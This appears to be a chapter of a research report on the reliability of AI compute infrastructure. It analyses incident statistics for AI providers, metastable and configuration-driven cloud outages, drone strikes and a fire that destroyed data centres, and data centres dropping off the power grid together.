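The recovery methods also work only if most of the site survives. A standby server loses power along with the rest of its rack. ByteDance speeds up restarts by keeping backup checkpoints on other machines in the training cluster instead of depending on remote storage. These copies protect the run against the loss of a few machines, but a fire could destroy them together with the originals. To resume the run, a company would then need a copy at another site and enough chips there to continue training.

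### Outages at AI services

A broken machine does less harm to a service that answers users' questions than to a training run, because other machines hold copies of the same model. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale* (2026) describes Archon, a system that can resend a request that times out. If a machine has more than about 30 failed connections or 50 failed requests in five minutes, Archon can stop using it while engineers investigate.

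One of Reflection AI's runs did both kinds of work at once, in a later stage of training where the model practised tasks and learned from the results. About 80% of the 10,500 chips ran the model on these tasks, and the rest updated its weights. The company recorded 99 failures in around four weeks. Only about 16% were in the part that updated the weights, where a failure meant restarting the whole job. Failures among the other chips usually meant replacing a few machines while the rest kept working. Automated systems resolved 89 of the 99 failures without human help.

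Services can survive the loss of single machines, so their serious outages should mostly involve something that many machines share. The published studies of causes are consistent with this, but their categories are broad. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services, and that the time needed to control these incidents differed markedly from the time needed in other cloud services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 severe incidents into failures of infrastructure, model settings, the software that runs the model, and operations. Its recommendations include more automatic switching to backups.

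*AIDA* (2026), a registry of disruptions at 30 AI providers from January 2025 to October 2026, is the fullest source on how often incidents occur and how long they last. After duplicates are removed, it lists slightly more than one incident a day for Anthropic and slightly less than one a day for OpenAI. The table separates out incidents that affected developers and lasted between 1 and 24 hours.

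| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 727 | 650 |
| Longer incidents | 303 | 175 |
| Total length of longer incidents | 838 hours | 887 hours |
| Average length | 2.8 hours | 5.1 hours |
| Share of the 22 months | 5.2% | 5.5% |

Anthropic had more of these incidents, but OpenAI's lasted longer, so their total durations are similar. The average durations are the closest measure here of recovery time, but they overstate the typical delay because they exclude incidents that ended within an hour.

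If these incidents had all been complete outages and none had overlapped, the two services would have been available less than 95% of the time. Their real availability was probably much higher, because many incidents affect only one model or cause errors for only some users. An availability figure on a provider's status page therefore depends on how the company counts these partial failures.

The counts also depend on how much each provider discloses. *AIDA* has only 41 incidents for Microsoft's and Amazon's managed AI services combined, and none in the longer category. Primary sources confirm 54% of those 41, compared with 97% for Anthropic and OpenAI. The managed services may be more reliable, but Microsoft and Amazon may also publish less about their failures.

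A customer who uses one provider as a backup for another needs to know whether the two providers' outages coincide. If the longer incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI were independent, both companies would have had incidents at the same time for about 46 hours of the 22 months. If a tenth of Anthropic's incident time came from something it shared with OpenAI, such as a cloud or network supplier, the overlap would be about 120 hours. Comparing the incidents' start and end times could distinguish these cases. However, a large overlap could also arise without a shared supplier, because users who lose one service may move to the other and overload it.

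## Case reports of software and control-system outages

After a large outage, companies often publish a step-by-step account of how one fault stopped thousands of healthy machines and why repairs took hours even after engineers had found the cause. Failure records, which count incidents, rarely include this detail. In the best-documented recent cases, the buildings and chips stayed intact, and the trouble began in software that many machines shared.

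### How an outage outlasts its cause

A metastable failure is an outage that sustains itself after its trigger is gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* to explain outages that looked different but followed the same pattern.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. If a client gets no answer within five seconds, it sends the request again, up to five times. A surge raises the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes.

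1. The server falls behind, and its queue fills to its limit of 150 requests.
2. A request at the back of the queue now has to wait 15 seconds, so the client gives up after five and sends another copy.
3. The server still processes the old copy, although nobody is waiting for the answer any more.
4. The surge ends and clients go back to making 5 new requests a second. But each request can now produce six copies, or up to 30 a second in all, so the queue stays full.

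In a simulation, the server had still not recovered half an hour after the surge ended. With a shorter queue, limited to 35 requests, it recovered because no request waited more than 3.5 seconds, so clients got their answers before giving up. The shorter queue turns away more requests during the surge, but it prevents a brief overload from becoming a long outage.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, prove that a service cannot get stuck if its normal load L is low enough. When the failure multiplies the load but leaves capacity unchanged, the condition is

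$$L < \frac{C}{w}$$

C is the server's capacity, and w is the largest factor by which a failure can multiply the load. In the example w is 6, so the safe load is about 1.7 requests a second, a third of the server's normal load. Staying below that limit would leave five-sixths of the server's capacity idle, which few operators would accept. Allowing only two retries would lower w to 3 and double the safe load. To recover from a failure in progress, operators usually have to turn away enough requests for the queue to clear, or restart the server and empty the queue.

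*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that turning requests away treats only a symptom of the underlying fault, which is that each component's attempt to recover disturbs another. It is sensible for a client to retry and for a server to answer every request, but together they can keep the service down. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that clients could prevent this by waiting longer after each failed attempt, or the server by handling new requests before retries. Both remedies require engineers to know where the harmful loop is, which in a large system they often learn only from an outage.

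Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports for such failures and identified 21, a few of them only plausible because the reports lacked detail. The 18 with a known duration lasted from ten minutes to just over three days, with a median of about five and a half hours. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers' mistakes and undetected bugs accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and surges in load played a part in about 35% of incidents.

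Metastable failures made up only about 3.5% of the reports, but they caused at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, over a decade. They seem to be much more common among the worst incidents than among incidents in general.

### AWS, October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, AWS's Northern Virginia region lost the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many of AWS's own services depend on. Programs find the database through the domain name system (DNS), and AWS automatically updates the database's addresses as machines enter and leave service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the planner writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of another program, the enactor, put the plans into effect. Each copy runs in its own availability zone, so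 losing one zone should not stop the updates.

The address disappeared because two enactors interfered with each other:

1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and another enactor quickly applied the latest.
3. The slow enactor finally reached the database's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
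4. The fast enactor deleted old plans as part of its routine clean-up, including the one that had just come back into use. This emptied the address record.

The deletion also stopped the automation from applying any further plan, so engineers had to restore the record by hand. They did this in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but AWS took another 12 hours to recover.

The delay came from the software that manages the physical servers in the region. It checks in with each server every few minutes to renew a lease, and a server without a valid lease cannot start new virtual machines. These checks need the database, so leases ran out during the outage. When the database returned, the management software tried to renew all the missing leases at once. This took so long that leases timed out before the software finished setting them up, which added more work to the queue. AWS calls this a congestive collapse.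 It fits the definition of a metastable failure because it continued after engineers had repaired the missing address.

AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the management software, which emptied their queues.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | The database's address disappears |
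| 12:38 am | Engineers trace the fault to DNS |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the address, and lease renewal begins |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit incoming work and begin the restarts |
| 5:28 am | All servers have leases again |
| 10:36 am | New virtual machines receive their network settings promptly |
| 1:50 pm | Customers can start virtual machines normally |
| 2:20 pm | AWS dates the end of the event |

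Another automatic safeguard made the outage worse that morning. New machines joined the load-balancing service before their network settings arrived, so they failed health checks, and the system then removed working capacity. Engineers disabled this safeguard at 9:36 am. Some customers' data-warehouse clusters remained unavailable until the early hours of the next day.

Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout, so a company that had enough of them and didn't need the affected services could have kept working.

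### Changes that reached every site

At AWS, most of the damage stayed in one region. In three other outages, a company sent a harmful change to machines throughout its network.

According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the company's outage on 11 December 2024 began when engineers tried to improve reliability by installing monitoring software on all of its hundreds of clusters. The clusters run Kubernetes, a widely used system for deciding which machine runs which program. The new software made every machine send the Kubernetes control plane a query that required work proportional to the size of the cluster. Doubling a cluster's size therefore doubled both the number of queries and the work each required, quadrupling the load. A test cluster a tenth the size of the largest would have had only a hundredth of the load, which helps to explain why testing revealed no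 problem.

Machines already answering users' questions should have kept working without the control plane, but they needed it to look up one another's addresses. Each machine cached those addresses, which hid the problem for up to 20 minutes. The first alerts came 22 minutes into a 29-minute rollout.

Engineers identified the cause within minutes, but to remove the monitoring software they needed the control plane that it had overloaded. They tried to get around this by shrinking the clusters, blocking new administrative queries and adding control-plane servers, all at the same time. The first cluster recovered 80 minutes after they identified the cause, and the whole outage lasted 4 hours and 22 minutes. Five months later, Isaacs and colleagues named an OpenAI outage as a recent metastable failure, probably meaning this one.

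The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 started in Service Control, which checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Google's incident report, reproduced in full by its customer Ventrata in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the fault to code introduced two weeks earlier. Engineers had released the code one region at a time as a precaution, but it did nothing until a certain kind of quota policy arrived. When someone entered a policy with blank fields, Google's database copied it to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed in all of them.

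Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. The smaller regions then began to recover. In the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they read from, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's public status page also depended on the failed systems, so the company could not post a notice for about an hour.

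BTW Media's *One policy every region* notes that virtual machines already in use mostly kept running, as they later did at AWS. A service that runs customers' AI models was the last product to recover, more than seven hours after the outage began. Google (2025) separately reports that Gmail, Docs and its other office products were disrupted for about five hours.

Cloudflare runs edge servers in hundreds of cities, and many websites receive their traffic through them. On 18 November 2025, its engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused a routine query to return duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The duplicates doubled the size of a file that helps the servers recognise automated visitors. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software that read it had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded that limit and crashed the software on the servers that received it.

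Cloudflare took much longer to diagnose its outage than OpenAI or Google did. It generated the file every five minutes, at first from a database that engineers had only partly updated, so good and bad versions alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack, especially because the company's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time. About two hours passed before they focused on replacing the file.

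Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first errors, and the last services recovered after five and a half hours. Cloudflare's later account, *Code Orange* (2025), puts the period of significant failure at only about 2 hours and 10 minutes. It also describes a second outage on 5 December, when another configuration change cut off 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes.

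### Identical software on 8.5 million machines

On 19 July 2024, an update to the security company CrowdStrike's software crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, fewer than 1% of those running Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the software expected 20 input fields and the update supplied 21. The software tried to read memory that it should not have, which crashed the whole computer. Airlines cancelled about 5,000 flights that day.

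The machines failed together because they ran the same security software on the same operating system. The faulty file was only for Windows, so Apple and Linux computers did not crash. The affected machines belonged to thousands of organisations in many countries, so geographical concentration did not cause the failure.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had crashed could not stay on long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to restart them one at a time and delete the faulty file. Where the disk was encrypted, they also had to type in a 48-digit recovery key, and some organisations had stored the keys on servers that had crashed too. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows software was back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

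Software faults can be slow to reverse even when the hardware is intact. If a bad update left 100,000 machines unable to start, and each needed ten minutes of a technician's time, a hundred technicians working around the clock would need about a week to repair them.

| Outage | Trigger | Shared component | Obstacle to repair | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Update with one field too many | Security software on Windows | Crashed machines needed repair by hand | 10 days to about 99% recovery |
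| OpenAI, December 2024 | New monitoring software | Kubernetes control planes | Engineers could not reach the control planes | 4.4 hours |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Quota policy with blank fields | Service Control | Restarting programs overloaded their database | Up to 2.7 hours, longer for some products |
| AWS, October 2025 | Two enactors interfering | DynamoDB's address record | Lease renewals collapsed, with no procedure for recovery | 14.5 hours |
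| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Database permissions change | File sent to every server | Staff suspected an attack, and security systems blocked access to tools | About 3 hours, 5.6 in full |

### Outages that happen together

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed within a few hours. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages of one chatbot are common but that losing all three together is unusual.

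The timing suggests that the Claude and Grok outages were connected. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives start times of about 13:23 UTC for Claude and 13:30 for Grok. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI later confirmed a failure at its Memphis compute centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic, which rents capacity in Memphis, blamed an "infrastructure issue" without naming a supplier. A failure at the Memphis site would explain both outages, but neither company has publicly confirmed that they shared a cause.

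OpenAI's problems started 80 minutes after Claude's. The company attributed them to a routing error that it fixed in about half an hour, but a second period of errors followed. Xinhua found no public confirmation of a cause common to all three companies. CircleID reported that Microsoft's, Amazon's and Cloudflare's status pages showed no major incident at the time. Some users reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged none.

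Coincidence is a reasonable explanation for OpenAI's trouble during Claude's outage. The *AIDA* registry lists nearly one OpenAI incident a day. If these start at random times, there is about an 11% chance that at least one would begin during Claude's outage, which lasted just under three hours. Many are minor, so an overlap that users noticed would be less likely. But Anthropic has had hundreds of incidents, and some would overlap with trouble at OpenAI by chance.

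A cluster of failures between 12 and 17 November 2026 looked more alarming and has even less evidence of a common cause. Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, lists six:

- Microsoft 365 failed worldwide for nearly 24 hours because of a bug that dated from July.
- Workday, which supplies personnel and accounting software, failed because its disaster-recovery system had an unintended connection to its live databases.
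- Overloaded routers led the US aviation authority to halt flights nationwide.
- United Airlines delayed flights because pilots could not obtain aircraft weights.
- JPMorgan Chase found a bug in systems on its own premises.
- Apple blamed an internal update.

None of the outages was a cyberattack, and neither officials nor the companies found a link between them. They were also listed together because someone noticed several in one week. Large organisations have outages all year, so some weeks will have several by chance.

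### Would more sites, other designs or separate control have helped?

Opening more sites would not have prevented the failures at OpenAI, Google or Cloudflare, which already had hundreds of clusters, regions across the world and servers in hundreds of cities, respectively. Having several regions did help at AWS, where customers who kept copies of their database tables outside Virginia could still use them, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. But AWS's data-warehouse service looked up users in Virginia whichever region a customer had chosen, so some customers elsewhere could not run queries for about an hour and a half. If the Memphis failure did stop both Claude and Grok, it is the clearest case of concentration among these outages, because a customer who kept one as a backup for the other would have lost both.

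Running a mix of software would have limited the damage from CrowdStrike's update, and an outage at Cloudflare shows how. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one. The new version crashed on the oversized file and returned errors. The old version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block suspected bots therefore turned away real people, while those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. Before engineers found the cause, they reduced the damage by moving two internal services back to the old version. The same input harmed both versions, as happened with the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but the old version failed less severely.

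Keeping copies in separate places does not protect against a software fault if the copies run the same code. Google's regions all crashed on the same policy. After a power failure in London in October 2026, Google Cloud (2026) found that the active and standby generator controllers had run identical logic and made the same mistake. These cases support the suspicion that the beta factor, the share of failures with a common cause, is much higher for identical software than for identical valves.

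Hierarchical management contributed to all five outages in the table, because in each case a central system distributed or managed something that every machine relied on. It also helped end some of them. Once Google's engineers had prepared their switch, it reached every region in about 15 minutes, and Cloudflare replaced its bad file everywhere in a single operation. Fifty independent operators with the same fault would each have had to learn of the fix and apply it. Central control helped CrowdStrike's customers much less, because the machines that most needed the fix could no longer receive it.

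The number of these cases doesn't show that central control makes outages more frequent. If a central team catches 99 bad changes and sends the hundredth to every machine, only the hundredth leads to a public report. AWS promises a public summary only when a problem has broad and significant effects on customers. Small operators' failures are also missing, since few people outside notice them. Case reports show that central control can spread a fault across the world in seconds, but comparing it with local control also requires the number of faults it stopped, which the reports don't provide.

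### Staged changes and their limits

The usual remedy is to try each change on a few machines before the rest. Cloudflare already did this for new software but not for configuration files, which reached most of its servers within seconds. It has since built a system called Snapstone, which the company says releases configuration changes gradually and can reverse them automatically, as it already did for software.

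In a staged rollout, the wait between stages has to be longer than a fault takes to appear. OpenAI's rollout went cluster by cluster, but the stored addresses hid the damage until it was nearly complete. Google's faulty code did no harm for two weeks, and the bug behind Microsoft's outage had no effect for about four months, so no practical wait would have revealed either. Google could have caught its fault by releasing the policy gradually as well as the code, or by testing the new code with blank fields.

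Safety measures also add parts that can fail. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) cites OpenAI's monitoring software as evidence for the blog's conjecture that reliable systems often fail through components meant to make them more reliable. AWS's redundant enactors and Workday's disaster-recovery system also fit this pattern, but the conjecture is hard to test because safeguards that work attract little attention. With only one enactor, AWS could not have had this collision, but losing a single zone could have stopped its address updates.

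### When engineers cannot reach the repair tools

OpenAI's engineers could not remove the faulty software because their tools depended on the system it had disabled. Other outages have caused similar problems. In both Cloudflare outages, the company's own security systems kept staff from tools they needed. Customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had failed. AWS had to repair some internal tools before the main recovery could proceed, and its customers could not open support cases for nearly three hours. BTW Media describes an earlier outage, in June 2019, when Google's network lost capacity in several US regions and the diagnostic tools had to compete for what remained.

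When engineers are locked out of a system, even a fault they understand can lead to a long outage, because they have no working part of the system from which to start repairs. They can avoid this by keeping at least one way in that works when everything else has stopped.

OpenAI promised emergency ("break-glass") access to its control planes and set out to let its services find one another without relying on the control planes. It also planned regular exercises in which staff rapidly replace an entire cluster. Cloudflare planned to review its emergency procedures, remove circular dependencies and train staff more often.

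These measures partly conflict with security. An intruder could also use an emergency route that bypasses the normal login checks, and at an AI company that route might lead to the model weights. Google faces a similar trade-off because it has promised to let requests through when a Service Control check fails. BTW Media argues that this is sensible for a quota check, since the company can settle the bill later, but that letting unauthorised requests through could do more harm than the outage.

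## Case reports of destroyed data centres and lost power

Fire and war can destroy machines and the data on them. Recovery then takes months, if it is possible at all, whereas engineers still had intact machines to restart after the software outages of 2024 and 2025. Drone strikes on AWS sites in the Gulf in March 2026 and a fire at a South Korean government data centre in September 2025 are two well-documented cases.

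### Drone strikes on AWS in the Gulf

AWS opened a cloud region in Bahrain in 2019 and another in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2022. The UAE region has three availability zones. On 1 March 2026, while Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks, objects struck a data centre in one of these zones and started a fire. Firefighters shut off both the main power and the backup generators while they put it out, according to AWS's statement in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

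A second zone soon failed and the third had problems. AWS said in a statement carried by Baxtel that, with two zones badly affected, many attempts to save or retrieve data failed. The next day AWS disclosed that drones had directly struck two of its UAE facilities, and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Fortune (2026) reported that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from fire suppression caused further damage.

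AWS's estimates of the repair time grew quickly. It first expected to need at least a day to restore power and connections, then stopped giving a time, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that by 3 March AWS expected a prolonged recovery. In April a disruption to a second zone in Bahrain took the whole Bahrain region offline. By the end of that month AWS was telling customers that restoration would take several months, and it had stopped billing them.

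On 15 September AWS announced that it had permanently lost everything customers held only in Bahrain, or only in the UAE zone that caught fire on the first day (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and replacing damaged equipment. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, nearly a year after the strikes.

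AWS says that most customers have resumed work in other regions. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* reports that AWS has not published how many customers permanently lost data or how much they lost.

### Why the zones failed together

Zones back one another up against local trouble such as a fire or a power cut. They have to be close together to do this well, because many services confirm a change only after copying it to a second zone. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so waiting for a reply adds half a millisecond to each change if the second site is 50 kilometres away, and 50 milliseconds if it is 5,000 kilometres away. Keeping the zones close enough to hold identical copies also exposes all the copies to the same war.

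Losing two zones out of three can also stop a service even though the third zone still works. Suppose a database keeps a copy in each zone and accepts a change once two copies have recorded it. The database keeps working if one zone burns down. If two do, it stops accepting changes, even if the third zone has a complete copy, because there is no second copy to record them. AWS said the damage in Bahrain went beyond what its multi-zone services were designed to withstand.

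Customers who had paid for a second zone in Bahrain lost their data just as single-zone customers did, unless they also had a copy elsewhere. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that customers are responsible for their own remote backups. Customers with these backups could restore their systems in another region.

Other customers recovered by copying out data they could still reach. Those in Bahrain had about a month between the first strike and the loss of the second zone, during which AWS was advising them to leave. Customers who kept everything in the UAE zone that burned on the first day probably had no chance to copy their data.

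A finished AI model is easy to protect by copying it. A model with two trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes, and a link that carries ten gigabits a second can copy it in under an hour. But each extra copy gives thieves another place to steal the model from, so a developer has to weigh the risk of theft against the risk of loss.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the strikes and said they had attacked Amazon for its support of the US military, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). If size and political ties attract attacks, a large provider's sites may face dangers that a small local firm's would not. But AWS could offer its customers regions on other continents, whereas a Bahraini company with one building would have had no other site to offer.

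### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs many of the government's computer systems from its headquarters in Daejeon. On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while 13 workers were replacing the batteries that protect the servers there from power cuts. The Korea Times (2025) reported that firefighters took nearly 22 hours to put the fire out completely. The fire destroyed 384 batteries and slightly injured one worker.

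By the first count, 647 government systems stopped after a fire at a data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, and 436 of them served the public. The fire destroyed only 96 of the 647. Staff shut down the other 551 as a precaution, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025). A backup system spread over several regions was not yet fully working, so most services had to wait for repairs in Daejeon.

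Officials took two weeks to establish that 709 systems had stopped, according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. The table uses the Interior Ministry's counts, which the newspaper published in articles including *309 National Information Resources Service Systems Restored After Fire* and *Full Restoration of National Information Resources Daejeon Center Systems Completed*.

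| Date | Days after the fire | Systems restored | Share of 709 | Restored per day since last count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 3 | 62 | 9% | 21 |
| 9 October | 13 | 193 | 27% | 13 |
| 15 October | 19 | 309 | 44% | 19 |
| 24 October | 28 | 481 | 68% | 19 |
| 14 November | 49 | 696 | 98% | 10 |
| 30 December | 95 | 709 | 100% | 0.3 |

If repairs went at a steady pace between these dates, half the systems were restored after about three weeks, and the average system was down for 23 days. Only the slowest few therefore took the 95 days reported for full recovery.

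Physical destruction explains only part of the delay. Four weeks after the fire, 228 systems were still down. The fire had destroyed 96, so at least 132 of those still down were undamaged. Staff restored the most important systems first, but 6 of the 40 in the top grade were still out at that point, according to Asia Business Daily's *Restoration Rate of Government Network Systems Reaches 67.8%*.

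The government at first planned to use its centre in Daegu to rebuild all 96 destroyed systems. It allowed two weeks to obtain the equipment and two to set up the systems, according to Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (2025). It eventually moved only 16 systems there and needed extra money for some of them. Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days* reports that the last three returned to service on 30 December. Like AWS's first estimate, the plan was far too optimistic, probably because officials made it before they knew the extent of the damage.

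Most of the data survived. Asia Business Daily reported that the director of NIRS named one exception, the G-Drive. The G-Drive stored civil servants' working files online and had no backup elsewhere. Staff could rebuild the other services from surviving data, but they could not recover files that existed only on the burned machines.

### Ukraine's move to foreign clouds

In February 2022, about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's parliament changed a law that had required government bodies to keep important state data inside the country. To prepare for the loss of its data centres, the government then copied registers and other records to data centres abroad that belonged to Amazon, Microsoft and other companies. Amazon also sent portable storage devices, which staff could fill with data and carry across the border. Officials were already moving the state's data abroad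 when a Russian missile hit a government data centre early in the war.

In this case, a few very large foreign companies made the Ukrainian state more resilient. They had spare capacity in safe countries and staff who could organise the transfer within weeks, and no Ukrainian provider could have offered both. But much of the published account comes from the companies themselves, and nobody knows how much the state would have lost without their help.

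Ukraine used Amazon's data centres to protect its data in 2022, and Amazon's data centres in the Gulf were targeted four years later. In both wars, data was safe if someone had copied it out of the war zone in time, regardless of who owned the data centres. But a government that relies on foreign clouds takes on other risks, such as a dispute with the provider or with the country that hosts the data.

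### Data centres that leave the grid together

Data centres can disturb the grid that supplies them. When the grid's voltage dips, a data centre stops drawing power from it and switches at once to batteries to protect the servers, then starts generators if the dip lasts. If many sites do this at the same time, power stations suddenly produce more than customers use. The grid's frequency then rises above its normal level (60 hertz in North America), and the voltage rises because less power is flowing through the lines.

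This happened in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest collection of data centres, on 10 July 2024. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, describes the event in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*:

1. A device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit.
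2. Automatic switches cut the line off and tried to reconnect it several times, as they should. Because the fault was still there, this caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second.
3. Many data centres had software that counted dips and moved the whole site to backup power after a set number, typically three in a minute.
4. At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours, because staff had to reconnect the sites by hand.

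The grid lost a total of about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centres. The utility's equipment had not disconnected any of them. Grid operators had long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not of so many customers. They brought the voltage down without serious trouble, and the frequency returned to normal in about four minutes.

A similar loss followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. That morning, a cable pulled free of its fitting on another Virginia line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. The resulting short circuits lasted two or three cycles of the current, or up to a twentieth of a second. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the preliminary findings of PJM, which runs the largest US grid, and Dominion, the local utility. About 2,970 megawatts of data-centre demand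 dropped off the grid first. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to drop off about a minute later.

PJM estimates that about 3,800 megawatts of demand disconnected in total, nearly five times San Diego's average demand. That was about 4% of demand on PJM's whole grid but 22% of demand in Dominion's area. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that sensors as far away as Chicago detected the disturbance. The grid's frequency reached 60.092 hertz, and PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. The data centres reconnected within half an hour, much faster than in 2024.

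The second wave is the more worrying part of this event because the sites that disconnected first created the high voltage that made others disconnect. Each failure also causes the next in Buldyrev and colleagues' model of coupled networks, where the result can be sudden total collapse. This cascade ended after one round because safety equipment and operators lowered the voltage. According to PJM, the grid suffered no significant harm. But the loss was two and a half times as large as the earlier ones, and data centres are still growing.

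Each data centre switched to backup power to protect its own servers, as it was designed to do. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, argued that the sites are too sensitive and should have stayed connected through such a brief fault. Staying connected would protect the grid but leave owners more exposed to voltage dips. Disconnecting is also risky for them, because the site then depends on batteries, switches and generators, and the Uptime Institute found that failures of this equipment are the leading cause of serious outages.

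Regulators have started to write rules. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that NERC issued its most serious level of alert about computing loads in May 2026. In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2026) ordered NERC to submit binding standards by the end of the year. PJM (2026) proposed its own connection requirements in September, and NERC and PJM both sent proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). When PJM discussed the July event, it expected NERC's first standards to leave out the most relevant requirement, which is how large a dip a data centre must tolerate before it may disconnect. That requirement was due to follow in 2027.

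### Power swings that wear out equipment

AI training also strains a site's own power supply. The chips in a training run all alternate between calculating and exchanging results at the same time, so their power draw rises and falls together. In *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, Malik (2026) reports that half the demand of a one-gigawatt site can come and go every few seconds, according to a company that builds small power grids. Another supplier says demand can briefly exceed a site's design capacity by as much as 50%.

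These swings make generators work harder and then ease off, which puts repeated stress on their moving parts. Batteries that smooth the swings wear out from charging and discharging each time. At one swing every four seconds, the equipment would go through about 7.9 million swings a year. The swings also damage cooling equipment, because the heat from the chips varies with the power they use.

Malik interviewed more than three dozen people in the industry. Several described broken cranks on small gas engines, and one said that turbines at SpaceXAI's original Colossus site in Memphis had cracked before the company added batteries. Some operators have had to replace smoothing batteries within months or even weeks. A person who helps finance data centres said that some are running only about 80% of the time, which would mean 73 days of downtime a year. The developer of a campus in West Texas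 has delayed its first power from 2027 to 2028 to meet Microsoft's requirement of 99.999% uptime, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year.

Many of these people sell equipment that would solve the problem, and the 80% figure comes from a single unnamed source. The interviews therefore show that the damage occurs, but not how common it is. Operators can reduce the swings by adding batteries and other storage, or by running meaningless calculations on the chips during pauses, which wastes electricity. A site that only answers users' questions should have a steadier load, because its chips handle separate requests that start and finish at different times.

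This kind of wear is more dangerous when sites are alike. If a company installs the same batteries at ten sites in the same year and runs similar training jobs at each, the batteries may wear out at about the same time. The sites would then all need replacements at once, and suppliers may not have enough.

### Restoring a service and rebuilding a site

A service can return long before its data centre is repaired. In the Gulf, customers with remote backups could restart in another region while AWS was still assessing the damage. More than six months later, AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE. The time to restore service matters most to users, while the time to repair the data centre determines how long the provider has to manage with less capacity.

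Rebuilding a destroyed AI data centre would involve at least the following steps.

| Step | What has to happen | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Authorities declare the site safe, and engineers assess the damage | Days after a small fire, no limit during a war |
| Power supply | The utility repairs the connection, or someone builds new generation | Up to a decade for new generation |
| Transformers | A manufacturer builds replacements to order | Often two years or more without a spare |
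| Building and cooling | Contractors clear the site, rebuild it and install pumps and chillers | Under a year for the building with a skilled contractor, longer if cooling equipment is scarce |
| Accelerators | The owner orders chips and technicians install them | Depends on the queue for chips |
| Staff | The operator brings back its team or trains a new one | Short if the old team is available |
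| Data | Staff copy models and records from another site | Under an hour for a model, impossible without a copy |

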